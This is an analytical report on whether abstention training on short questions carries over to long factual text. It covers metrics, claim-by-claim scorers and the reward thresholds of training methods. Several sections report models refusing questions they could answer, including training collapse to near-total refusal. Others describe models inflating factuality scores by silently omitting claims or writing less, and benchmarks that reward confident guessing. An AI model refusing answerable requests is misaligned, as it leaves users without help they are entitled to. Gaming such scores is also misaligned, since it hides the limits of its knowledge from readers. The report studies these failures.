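# Does training on short answers teach language models to admit doubt in long factual text?

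## The question, and the terms needed to follow it

A large language model is a program that writes text one fragment at a time, each a plausible continuation of the ones before. It retains many facts from the text its developers train it on, so it can answer many questions correctly without looking anything up. It also produces false statements that read as smoothly as true ones, which researchers call hallucinations. One remedy is to train the model to decline questions it would otherwise get wrong, or to state how confident it is. Most of this training uses questions with a single short answer, such as a date or a name, that a program can easily check. But many people want longer text from an assistant, such as a biography, an account of a disease, or a report. It is unclear whether a model that has learned to admit doubt in short answers will also do so in long ones.

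In an invented example, a user asks a model for the birth year of a little-known nineteenth-century botanist, and the model replies "I don't know". The user then asks for a short biography of her. The model writes a fluent paragraph that gives her birthplace as Graz and her birth year as 1847, names the professor who taught her, and credits her with a book on the plants of the eastern Alps. The paragraph expresses no doubt about the year, although the model had replied "I don't know" when asked for it a minute earlier.

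The contradiction alone does not show which reply was at fault. If 1847 is wrong, the biography should have admitted a gap, but if it is right, the model had learned the date and should not have refused to give it. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs the true answer and a separate test of whether the model has learned it. *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides a set of questions for this purpose, pairing each request for a paragraph with separate short questions about the same facts. It describes short-form answers as usually under ten words and long-form answers as usually over 100, and notes that the longer answers often mix true and false statements.

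*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) points out that a model can give Einstein's birth date correctly when a user asks for it alone and get it wrong in a text about his life. This problem is easy to confuse with the botanist's case, where the model admits in a short answer that it doesn't know a fact but fails to admit this in a longer text. Only the botanist's case bears directly on whether training a model to admit doubt transfers. Transfer means a change in behaviour on a kind of task that was absent from the training data.

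### What doubt can look like in a paragraph

If training on short questions does carry over to the biography, the model might refuse the request, replying that it has no reliable information about the botanist. It might hedge, writing the biography but giving "probably in the 1840s, though I am not sure" for the birth year. Or it might omit, covering Graz, the professor and the flora but leaving out the birth year without saying so.

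Hedging applies to individual claims, so a reply can be firm in one sentence and doubtful in the next. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) gives the example of a two-sentence reply that states flatly that Barack Obama is an American politician but hedges his birth year with "I think" and "I'm not sure". The paper defines a reply as faithful when the firmness of each assertion matches the model's own confidence in it. A blanket warning at the top of a biography would fail this test because it casts equal doubt on correct and made-up claims.

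Different forms of doubt affect a score differently. A biography with ten claims, seven of them true, has an accuracy of 70% when checked claim by claim. If the model omits two of the false claims, accuracy rises to seven in eight, or 87.5%, but the reader learns nothing about where the model's knowledge stops. If the model hedges those two claims instead, the score depends on whether hedged claims count as false, as true, or not at all. If the model refuses to write the biography, there are no claims to score.

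Benchmark designers have dealt with parts of this problem. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) note in *HalluHard* that a model can inflate its accuracy by making fewer and less informative claims. To limit this effect, they check a fixed sample of up to five claims from each reply. *KGHaluBench* (2026) has models write overviews of about 200 words and uses a small language model to label each reply as a whole "Abstained" or "Answered". A reply made up of generic disclaimers counts as abstaining. These labels catch refusals, but there is no label for an overview that is sound except for one doubtful date.

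*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses "abstention" much more broadly, to cover a plain "I don't know", an answer with caveats, and a detailed reply that answers only some aspects of the question. This suits its purpose, which is to find out whether models recognize that a question has no definite answer. Applied to biographies, the broad definition would combine two opposite results. A rise in "abstention" could mean that the model now flags exactly the birth years it lacks, or that it now refuses biographies it could mostly have written correctly. The definition would also miss silent omissions. This report therefore uses "abstention" to mean an open refusal to answer all or part of a question, and counts hedging and omission separately.

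### Putting a number on doubt

Some models attach a figure to an answer, such as "80% confident". Such figures are calibrated when they match how often the answers are right, so four in five answers marked 80% should be correct. Researchers commonly report three measures.

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by stated confidence, then averages the gap between mean confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, giving more weight to bins with more answers. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each answer's stated confidence and its outcome, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Lower is better for both. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the order of the confidence values, not their size. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong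 one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A small example shows how they can differ. A model gives ten answers and gets six right, four of the first five and two of the last five. The table compares three ways of assigning confidence to these answers.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on the first five, 60% on the last five | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
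| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% on the first five, 40% on the last five | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

In the top row, the model is overconfident by 10 points on the first five answers and by 20 on the last five, which gives an ECE of 0.15. The flat 60% has a perfect ECE but doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Changing 90% and 60% to 80% and 40% removes the calibration error but doesn't change AUROC, because the answers stay in the same order. The Brier score penalizes both poor calibration and failure to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, and it is best for the bottom row.

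None of this carries over neatly to ordinary hedges, because "I am not sure" is either present or absent. Yang and colleagues therefore set ECE and AUROC aside. They sort facts by whether the model knows them, then measure the share of unknown facts it flags as uncertain and the share of known facts it states correctly. A model can score well on the first measure by hedging everything and on the second by hedging nothing, so the two need to be read together.

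To their knowledge, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) were the first to show a model expressing calibrated confidence in words, in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*. They tested GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, on arithmetic. They measured how often GPT-3 got each type of problem right and used that rate as the confidence label for every answer of that type. The labels were crude, so 10 × 10 = 100 could get a low confidence label because GPT-3 failed most two-digit multiplications. They then fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 labelled addition and subtraction problems and tested it on different ones.

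That experiment already tested transfer, and the transfer was partial. On questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime below 208, the fine-tuned model beat a baseline that always gave the same confidence, with a Brier score of 0.220 against 0.341. On multiplication and division, its Brier score was about the same as the baseline's (0.155 against 0.153), and it did clearly worse on a binned calibration error similar to ECE (0.190 against 0.085). The training and test problems differed in content and difficulty, but every answer in both was a single number.

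### How a model learns to decline

In abstention training, researchers first decide what the model does not know. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers from the model to each trivia question and by default counted the question as known only if all ten were right. They used a stock refusal as the correct reply to unknown questions and one of the model's own right answers as the correct reply to known ones.

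The simplest way to use such data is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on questions paired with desired replies to make those replies more likely. Cheng and colleagues found that SFT reduced wrong answers but also made the model refuse some questions it could answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of replies to the same question, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other. If the model knows the answer, the correct answer is preferred to "I don't know"; if it doesn't, "I don't know" is preferred to the model's own wrong answer. Training on these pairs reduced the unnecessary refusals. In the best result, Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open model from Meta, answered correctly or properly declined on 78.96% of the test questions.

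Hedging rates from different studies are not directly comparable, because the studies use different tests for whether a model knows a fact. *UNCLE*, by Yang and colleagues, counts a fact as known if at least one of five sampled answers is right. If a model gets a fact right three times in ten, this rule will count the fact as known about 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83). Cheng and colleagues' default rule will almost certainly count it as unknown. Hedging on that fact is therefore proper caution under Cheng and colleagues' rule but usually a fault under *UNCLE*'s.

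Recent work mostly uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates replies and is adjusted according to the rewards they earn. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the usual algorithm, the model generates several replies to one question, and the update favours those that score above the group's average over those that score below it. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. With only two rewards, where anything but a right answer earns −1, abstaining scores the same as a wrong guess, so training does not favour it.

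Whether the zero reward for a refusal makes refusing more or less likely depends on the other answers in the group. In a group of one refusal and three wrong answers, the average reward is −0.75, so the refusal is above average and the update makes refusing more likely. In a group of two right answers, one refusal and one wrong answer, the average is +0.25, so the update makes refusing less likely. Averaged over four sets of short questions, without retrieved documents, Llama 3.1 8B gave wrong answers 53.1% of the time before this training and 20.5% after it, while right answers fell only slightly, from 32.1% to 31.0%. Training with the two-way reward raised wrong answers to 63.3%.

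Other researchers have found the three-way reward less stable. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, observed that early in training, most of the groups of replies that teach the model anything about refusing contain only wrong answers and refusals. These groups all push the model toward refusing, and in one configuration it soon refused every question. All replies then earn the same reward, so learning stops. *KARL* instead gives abstaining +1 when no reply in the group is right and −1 when at least one is. In an opening stage, half the data rewards only right answers, which keeps the model from learning to refuse everything. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Llama 3.1 8B trained this way gave 42.7% right and 16.7% wrong answers, compared with 34.9% and 11.5% under the fixed three-way reward. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) lists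 similar problems, including vanishing gradients and a gradual loss of refusals, in several other methods and offers a theory that derives them.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*. They argue that a single score cannot show which model abstains better. If one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right, the first hallucinates far less and the second gets far more questions right, but neither figure isolates the skill of choosing when to answer. They therefore compare error rates at the same share of questions answered. Compared this way, most of the advantage of abstention training came from better answers, and little from better refusals. They propose training a model for accuracy alone, then withholding low-confidence answers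 using a probe, a separate classifier that reads the model's internal activations. This method's mean error rate was 8.1 and 9.4 points below those of two other methods, but only 1.5 points below that of Wei and colleagues' method, which it beat in 17 of 27 comparisons.

All of these methods treat a reply as one unit that is right, wrong or withheld. A biography with seven true claims and three false ones fits none of these categories, and a threshold that withholds whole answers would discard the true claims along with the false ones. Gao and colleagues list as a limitation that their discrete rewards are less suited to long or open-ended text. Their tests of generalisation covered other trivia, biomedical questions, multiple choice and reasoning problems, but not writing paragraphs.

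### Answers from memory

The question of transfer mainly concerns models that answer from memory, without searching the web. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search scored 95.1% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, which leaves few gaps to admit. In their own benchmark of longer conversations on law, research, medicine and coding, search cut the average hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning. Many of the remaining errors were misreadings of sources. On research questions with search, GPT-5.2 with reasoning cited a wrong or non-existent source for only 6.4% of claims, but for 51.6% the source did not support the content of the claim. A model can make that mistake with the right document open, so how often it does so is weak evidence of whether it can recognise the limits of its own memory.

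## Scoring a paragraph claim by claim

A researcher has to check a biography's claims before judging whether the model admitted doubt in the right places, and even a single sentence can be too large to check as one unit. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FActScore* that 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported information, so they split each text into atomic claims, the smallest statements that a checker can verify on their own, and compared each one with Wikipedia.

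Two later scorers adapted this method to other kinds of text. Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind published SAFE in 2024, and Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) proposed VeriScore as an improvement on both SAFE and the original method. All three scorers follow similar steps but carry them out differently, which affects how each handles a sentence that expresses doubt.

### From text to verdicts

A language model first splits the text into claims. FActScore uses short statements that each contain one piece of information. For example, one sentence about Ylona Garcia's television appearances yields eight statements, including that *ASAP* is a TV show and what its letters stand for. SAFE uses nearly the same prompt. VeriScore extracts claims that describe one event or state, together with its time and place, and skips content that no source could confirm, such as opinions and advice. It treats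 "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" as one claim, so a wrong year would make the whole claim unsupported. If the sentence were split into three claims, a wrong year would still leave two of the three supported.

Finer splitting also gives some remarks more weight than others, because every claim counts equally. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, lists equal weight among its basic assumptions. Song and colleagues show an example in which SAFE splits one remark about the museum Longwood House into four overlapping claims: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best of these, and one of the best in the world. Overlapping claims like these add to a biography's count of supported claims but tell the reader little.

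Song and colleagues asked three raters to compare the claims that SAFE and VeriScore extracted from 120 texts. The raters preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 judgements. But the set-up favoured VeriScore, because raters had to pick the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore is designed to produce. The researchers also left out SAFE's relevance check, which might have removed some of the unverifiable claims.

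The next step makes each claim self-contained, since nobody can check "She studied there" without knowing who and where. FActScore leaves pronouns in place, which does little harm because it checks every claim against the Wikipedia article on the biography's subject. SAFE searches Google, so it uses a language model to fill in the names in each claim and then decide whether the claim is relevant enough to check. When Song and colleagues ran these steps on five texts, the relevance check removed 11% of 211 claims, and 58% of the removed claims were relevant. VeriScore fills in the names while splitting the text into claims, using up to three sentences before the current one and one sentence after it as context.

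The scorer then looks for evidence. FActScore counts a claim as correct only if Wikipedia supports it, so it can reject true claims. Min and colleagues took 30 claims about little-known people that Wikipedia did not support, searched the whole web for evidence, and found support for three. VeriScore searches Google for each claim and collects the titles, links and short snippets of up to ten results.

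Finally, a human or a language model judges each claim against the evidence. VeriScore counts a claim as supported only if the evidence supports every part of it. It labels every other claim "unsupported", whether the evidence contradicts the claim or is inconclusive. When human annotators judged 320 claims against search results, they found 55% supported, 2.8% contradicted and about 42% inconclusive. Song and colleagues examined 15 of the inconclusive claims further. They confirmed one from the full web page, found two too vague to check, and found weak evidence against only one of the other twelve. A model that learns to leave out "unsupported" claims may therefore be leaving out claims that are hard to look up, whether or not they are false.

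The best automatic version of FActScore gave ChatGPT's biographies 58.7%, close to the 58.3% from human annotators. These are averages, so wrong verdicts in opposite directions cancel out, and Min and colleagues caution that their estimator makes mistakes on individual claims. Those mistakes are a larger problem for researchers studying doubt, who need to know whether the particular claim a model hedged was right. The choice of judge, evidence source or relevance filter can also shift a score by itself.

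### Precision, recall and the choice of K

Let T be the number of claims in a reply and S the number that the evidence supports. The usual measures are:

- precision = S / T
- recall at K = min(1, S / K)
- F1@K = 2 × precision × recall at K / (precision + recall at K), or 0 if S = 0

FActScore measures only precision, so a model can raise its score by writing less. In Min and colleagues' larger comparison, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision, although GPT-4 wrote 61 claims per biography and ChatGPT wrote 37. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate and the average number of claims alongside the score.

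SAFE's F1@K, which VeriScore adopted, also measures completeness, treating K supported claims as a complete answer. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that K is necessary because nobody can list every fact that an open-ended answer should contain. Researchers compute the score for each reply and then average, so a biography with three claims affects the average as much as one with forty.

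For example, a model might write a biography with 20 claims, 12 of them supported. After abstention training, it might write the same biography but omit five unsupported claims and three supported ones, without noting the omissions. Nine of the remaining 12 claims are supported, so precision rises from 12/20 (0.60) to 9/12 (0.75).

Whether F1@K rises too depends on K, which researchers set in different ways. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims that VeriScore extracts per reply, across all models, for each kind of prompt. For biographies, this was 26. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims. *FactAlign* (2024) fixes K at 100 and, following SAFE's procedure, asks the model for as many details and examples as possible. The table applies each rule to the example, as if these two biographies were the whole test.

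| Rule for K | K | Recall before → after | F1@K before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median number of supported claims | 10.5 | 1.00 → 0.86 | 0.75 → 0.80 |
| Median number of extracted claims | 16 | 0.75 → 0.56 | 0.67 → 0.64 |
| Fixed at 100 | 100 | 0.12 → 0.09 | 0.20 → 0.16 |

The training looks like a success under the first rule and a failure under the other two, although the texts are identical. When S is below K, F1@K simplifies to 2S / (T + K). If K is large, T hardly matters, so the score depends mostly on the number of supported claims and rises little when false ones are removed.

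A similar effect appeared in Song and colleagues' results on FreshQA, a set of questions that mostly need short answers. GPT-4o had a higher share of supported claims than Claude 3 Haiku, 74.7% against 72.7%. But GPT-4o averaged only 3.39 claims per reply, below the K of 4, while Claude 3 Haiku averaged 5.5 and received the higher VeriScore.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) replaces K with a list of reference facts extracted from documents retrieved for the request. Recall then measures how fully the reply covers those facts. This shows which facts are missing, such as a birth year, while recall at K reflects only the number of supported claims. The list still depends on what the search returns, and it does not show whether the model had learned the missing fact.

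### How the scorers treat doubt

None of the three scorers has a category for doubt. The table shows how each would treat three replies about the botanist from the earlier example. Most entries are inferred from the scorers' rules, because the developers did not test the scorers on hedged text.

| Reply | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She was probably born in 1847" | Supported or unsupported, with no credit for "probably" | The same, unless the relevance check removes it | Could count as an ordinary claim or drop out |
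| "It is unclear whether she married" | Can count as an error | Can count as an error or drop out | Probably drops out |
| Refusal to write the biography | Left out of the average | F1@K of 0 | F1@K of 0 |

FActScore's annotators could label a claim as supported, not supported or irrelevant, and irrelevant claims still count towards T. In a reply about Zamfir Arbore, the search-based assistant PerplexityAI wrote that his life was not well documented and that little information was available. The annotators marked this as not supported. Such an admission lowers precision as much as an invented birthplace would, whereas leaving the sentence out would not lower it.

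VeriScore's prompt tells the extracting model to leave out hypotheticals, opinions and personal experiences, and to write "No verifiable claim" if nothing remains. The model would probably leave out a sentence about what is unclear. The prompt doesn't mention words such as "probably" or "I think", so the model might keep the hedge, delete it or skip the claim. Human judges also disagree about such wording. For a claim about traits that parents "can" choose, two of Song and colleagues' annotators accepted evidence saying that parents "could", and the third called it inconclusive.

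How a scorer treats hedges can change the score substantially. Suppose the model in the 20-claim example hedges the eight claims after training instead of dropping them. If the scorer ignores the hedges, precision stays at its pre-training value of 0.60. If it skips the hedged claims, precision rises to 0.75, the same as for silent omission. If it counts every hedged claim as unsupported, precision falls to 9/20, or 0.45. With K held at 16, F1@K is 0.67, 0.64 or 0.50, respectively. In all three cases the reader gets the same biography, with warnings on five of its eight unsupported claims and on three correct claims.

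Refusals cause a different problem because FActScore averages only over the prompts that a model answers. In Min and colleagues' human evaluation, ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the biographies and scored 58.3%, while InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, declined 0.5% and scored 42.5%. Counting each refusal as zero, as F1@K does, would lower ChatGPT to 50.0% and InstructGPT to 42.3%, roughly halving the gap. Neither method shows whether ChatGPT refused the right biographies, since FActScore ignores refusals even on subjects that the model knows well, and counting refusals as zero penalises a justified refusal as heavily as a text with no supported claims.

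A refusal can even get perfect precision. If a model replies that it has no reliable information about "this nineteenth-century botanist", a scorer that doesn't recognise the refusal might extract one claim, that she was a nineteenth-century botanist. If the evidence supports that claim, precision is 1/1, though F1@K with K at 16 would be only 0.12.

### Tasks with answers known in advance

Errors can enter at every step, from splitting a paragraph into claims to judging them. Researchers can avoid these errors by setting tasks whose entire long answer a program can compute beforehand. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) introduces the SALT benchmark, which is built from such tasks. Its six main tasks include multiplying matrices, converting a DNA sequence into its complement, predicting the output of a Python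 function, and listing in order all the words of one category, such as colours, in a passage. A program can generate unlimited new instances, so models cannot have memorised the test. The six tasks contain 54,797 units, such as single matrix entries or single words.

The model places its final answer between fixed markers. A program splits the answer at the commas or spaces and compares each unit with the correct unit in the same position. A unit is right only if it matches exactly. Scoring therefore doesn't need a language model to split the text, a search engine to find evidence or a judge to interpret it. The researchers compute confidence mainly from the probabilities the model assigned to the text it wrote, and they note that extracting claims separates confidence from the original context.

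Amit and colleagues also work out how much judging errors distort AUROC, which measures whether right answers receive higher confidence than wrong ones. If a set has equal numbers of right and wrong claims and the judge mislabels a random share e of them, a true AUROC of A is expected to move towards 0.5 by e × |2A − 1|. With 10% of the labels wrong, a true AUROC of 1.0 is measured as 0.90 and one of 0.70 as 0.66. Random errors therefore lower the score more for a model that separates right from wrong claims well than for one that does so poorly. Errors that correlate with the confidence scores can systematically distort comparisons between methods.

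Because the answers are known, researchers can also compare units within a single reply. If they pool units from many replies, a model can score well by being more confident on easy tasks than on hard ones, even if it cannot find the errors in any one answer. Comparing only units from the same reply removes this advantage. On this stricter test, many of the more than 50 models scored between 0.45 and 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. Similarly, a model could look well calibrated on biographies simply because it is more confident about famous people.

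SALT avoids much of the noise in claim-by-claim scoring, but it is a poor test of how models express doubt in prose. Its tasks require computing and copying, so its results, including those on errors later in a text, do not show what a model does when it has never learned a fact. Its fixed format also keeps a model from saying that it doesn't know something.

Matching by position also penalizes omissions far more than wrong guesses. If the correct sequence is A, B, C, D, E and the model writes A, C, D, E, only the first unit counts as right, although all four are correct. If the model had guessed wrongly in place of B, it would have lost only that unit. Amit and colleagues tried an algorithm that realigns the sequences, and precision rose, especially on a logic task. They kept the strict version for their main results because a right value in the wrong place is often as harmful as a wrong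 one. That is reasonable for a matrix, but omitting the birth year from a biography doesn't make the place of death wrong.

### What a test of transfer has to report

In the 20-claim example, the trained model dropped three supported claims. Training made it needlessly cautious if it knows these facts, but leaving them out was sensible if they were lucky guesses that it would get wrong or decline when asked about them separately. Precision, recall and F1@K are the same in both cases, so an evaluation meant to show transfer has to score known and unknown facts separately, as *UNCLE* does with five measures.

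The five dropped errors are also weak evidence on their own. A model that dropped eight of the 20 claims at random would lose five or more unsupported ones about 11% of the time. Min and colleagues found that claims near the end of a biography are less often supported, so a model could beat chance and gain precision by stopping early, without identifying doubtful claims. Researchers can check for this by comparing the trained model's text with the untrained model's text cut to the same number of claims.

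Hedges and omissions need separate counts, because a scorer that skips hedged claims treats both the same, although only a hedge warns the reader. A scorer can count hedges from the text alone, but to count omissions it needs a list of facts the reply could have covered, drawn from a fixed set of questions or from what the model wrote before training.

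## What the rewards teach: one answer against many claims

The rewards used in short-answer training limit what a model could carry over to writing a biography. Under each reward scheme, answering earns more on average than abstaining only when the model's chance of being right is above a threshold, called the break-even confidence.

### The break-even confidence

Suppose a right answer earns +1, abstaining earns a, and a wrong answer earns −c. If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p − c(1 − p) on average. This is more than a when

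p > (a + c) / (1 + c)

If a right answer earns r instead of 1, the threshold's denominator becomes r + c. Adding the same amount to all three rewards doesn't change the threshold, which depends only on the differences between them.

Published rewards imply very different confidence thresholds for answering rather than abstaining. KnowRL, a reinforcement-learning method from 2025, gives +2 for a right answer, +1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so its break-even confidence is (1 + 1) / (2 + 1), or 2/3. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives 1, 0.1 and 0 for the same outcomes, so its break-even confidence is 0.1.

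| Reward scheme | Right | Abstain | Wrong | Break-even confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wang and colleagues, short questions | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| TruthRL | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| KnowRL | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.67 |

A model that is 30% sure of the botanist's birth year earns the most reward on average by giving it under Wang and colleagues' reward, but by withholding it under TruthRL's or KnowRL's. In a test of transfer, a model trained with a confidence threshold of 0.1 is therefore doing what its training favoured if it includes a claim it is 30% sure of in a biography.

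Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *TIAR* that a fixed threshold of 0.5 ignores how hard each question is, and they derive an abstention reward for each question of 1 − 2p, where p is the share of the model's attempts that are right. The threshold stays at 0.5, because answering earns 2p − 1 on average, which is less than 1 − 2p only when p is below 0.5. The new reward doubles the difference between the average rewards for answering and abstaining, from 0.4 to 0.8 for a model that is 30% sure.

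*KARL*, by Gao and colleagues, does move the confidence threshold for answering, because it rewards abstaining only if no reply in the group is right. In a group of eight where the other seven replies all attempt an answer, abstaining earns more reward on average when (1 − p)⁷ is greater than p, where p is the chance that an attempted answer is right. The break-even confidence is therefore about 0.20. If only three of the others attempt an answer, it rises to about 0.32, so the threshold goes up as the model abstains more often.

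### Why accuracy tests reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply this reasoning to the tests on which developers compete. If abstaining and a wrong answer both score 0, the break-even confidence is 0, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies against a rubric, and an admission of ignorance may score below a "fair" reply that contains invented facts.

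Kalai and colleagues propose that each test state a confidence threshold t in its instructions and deduct t / (1 − t) points for a mistake. With a = 0, the formula above then gives a break-even confidence of t. A threshold of 0.9 requires a penalty of 9. For 0.75 the paper lists a penalty of 2, but t / (1 − t) gives 3, and a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of 2/3. Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to use this scoring, because a few separate hallucination tests would have little effect while many other tests reward guessing.

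IBM's news site, IBM Think, reported that on SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini seemed more accurate than a smaller GPT-5 model but was wrong 75% of the time, while the GPT-5 model abstained more and made fewer mistakes. Since o4-mini was right on at most 25% of the questions, it would have scored −50 or lower per 100 questions if each correct answer earned a point and each mistake lost one.

The argument shows what the best test-taker would do, but not how much of a real model's overconfidence comes from tests. Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical" in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the paper he co-wrote. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the point about guessing but lists other causes, including rewards based on human ratings, which favour confident replies whether or not they are right, and fine-tuning that sharpens a model's probabilities. Changing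 how benchmarks are scored would remove neither of these causes.

According to IBM Think, Kate Soule, who works on IBM's Granite models, raised a different concern on the *Mixture of Experts* podcast, that a model that says "I don't know" to everything is not useful either. Under Kalai and colleagues' scoring, such a model gets 0, which is less than a model gets if it answers only when its confidence is above t. But 0 is more than a model gets if it answers everything and is right less often than t, and abstention training often starts from such a model.

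### When training overshoots

A break-even confidence describes the best policy under a reward, but training may not reach that policy. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* analyses rewards of +1, 0 and −λ, for which the break-even confidence is λ / (1 + λ). In its simplified model, a single quantity sets the probability s of answering a question, and each training step changes that quantity in proportion to s(1 − s). This factor is 0.25 at s = 0.5 but about 0.001 at s = 0.001, so training barely changes a model that rarely answers.

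Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The analysis shows that the penalty's pull back toward answering contains the same factor and fades at the same time. The collapse also requires that answering everything loses points on average and that the decision to answer rests on something all questions share. Wrong answers to hard questions then also make the model less willing to answer easy ones.

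The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, using trivia questions. They restricted the first fragment of each reply to one of two options, answer or refuse, so they could measure the probability of answering. On 500 held-out questions that the model could answer, the median probability fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer those questions, the model was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions and left everything else unchanged, and the median stayed at 1.000. In a single run with a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, the probability of answering fell just as quickly, stayed low for about 6,000 steps and then partly recovered.

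This failure is easy to miss. As a model refuses more questions, its average reward rises from a negative number towards zero, which looks like progress on a training chart.

The common GRPO algorithm adds a further distortion because it divides each reward by the standard deviation of rewards in the group. For example, a penalty of 4.5 for a wrong answer should give a break-even confidence of 0.82. But in a group of eight replies with one answer and seven refusals, a right answer scores +2.65 after scaling and a wrong one −2.65, whatever the size of the penalty. Once answers are rare, the effective threshold is therefore 0.5, and training encourages the model to answer questions on which it is between 50% and 82% sure, which the penalty was meant to discourage.

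The same cancellation affects small rewards for refusing. In a group of seven wrong answers and one refusal, the refusal scores +2.65 whether it earns 0.1 or 1. This may help explain why Wang and colleagues' models learned to refuse early in training, well before their accuracy rose, even though the reward for refusing was only 0.1.

Training can also lead a model to answer every question. Gao and colleagues found that rewarding only right answers soon eliminated refusals. When they then switched such a model to *KARL*'s reward, refusals did not return, because the model no longer produced any that the reward could reinforce. It ended with 55.5% right and 44.5% wrong answers on Natural Questions. Pan and colleagues saw another kind of instability when they scaled their adjustment for abstaining by different factors. Accuracy and the quality of abstention both collapsed at 0.3 but not at 0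 or 1. They ran each setting only once, so chance may have played a part.

These results do not contradict the gains reported for TruthRL. Its penalty is 1, so its intended threshold is already 0.5, and its training questions may be easy enough that a model would not lose points overall by answering all of them. The collapse experiments used question sets built so that answering everything would lose points, and they did not test freely worded refusals.

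They propose making the model answer every question and state its confidence during training, and withholding low-confidence answers only afterward. The reward combines a Brier score for the confidence with a larger reward for being right. The larger reward is necessary because, under the Brier score alone, a model that is right 30% of the time could score better by always answering wrongly and reporting 0% confidence. With this combined reward, the share of questions that the 1.5B model answered after filtering rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%.

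### Rewards for whole paragraphs

In a biography, a model has an incentive to guess if adding one more claim raises the reward. Kalai and colleagues mostly discuss single questions, but they suggest that a biography could count as an error if it contains any falsehood. This reverses the incentive to guess, because a grader that checks only for falsehoods gives its best marks to texts with very few claims. Guessing raises the reward only if the grader also requires completeness.

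Wang and colleagues' reward for long answers works much like this. A reply earns 1 only if the evidence supports every claim. If a reply makes ten independent claims, each 90% likely to be right, the chance that all are right is only 35% (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), and each further claim lowers that chance unless it is certain. To discourage very short replies, Wang and colleagues deduct up to 0.2 for a lack of detail. This is a weak deterrent, because a bare reply that is certain to be right still earns 0.8, and a detailed reply with ten claims has a higher expected reward only if each claim is about 98% likely to be right.

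Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, instead reward each claim separately in their CURE method. A claim earns z − 0.6, where z is 1 if the claim is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the reply earns the sum. Including a claim therefore raises the expected reward when its probability p of being right is above 0.6, whatever else the reply contains. If the deduction were 1.0, a right claim would earn nothing and a wrong one would lose a point, so the model would do best to make no claims. Liu and Wang found that this setting made the model more conservative and lowered recall.

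Rewards based on ratios behave differently. Under S / (1 + T), which researchers have used in factuality fine-tuning, adding a claim changes the expected reward to (S + p) / (2 + T), which is an increase only if p exceeds the current reward. The same algebra gives a threshold of S / T for plain precision and, while S is below K, S / (T + K) for F1@K. The table applies these rules to the 20-claim biography from the previous section and to a version without five of its unsupported claims.

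| Reward | Break-even confidence for one more claim, 12 of 20 supported | 12 of 15 supported |
|---|---|---|
| Every claim must be right | 1 | 1 |
| S / T | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| S / (1 + T) | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Sum of z − 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| F1@K with K = 16 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

The value of 1 for the all-or-nothing reward applies to a text that could still be entirely right. Under S / (1 + T), the model should include a birth year it is 65% sure of in the first biography but leave it out of the second, even though it is equally sure of the year in both. Under F1@K, adding a claim can raise the expected reward even if the claim is more likely to be false than true. No reward in the table gives credit for hedging, so a model that follows any of them has reason to omit doubtful claims but no reason to flag them.

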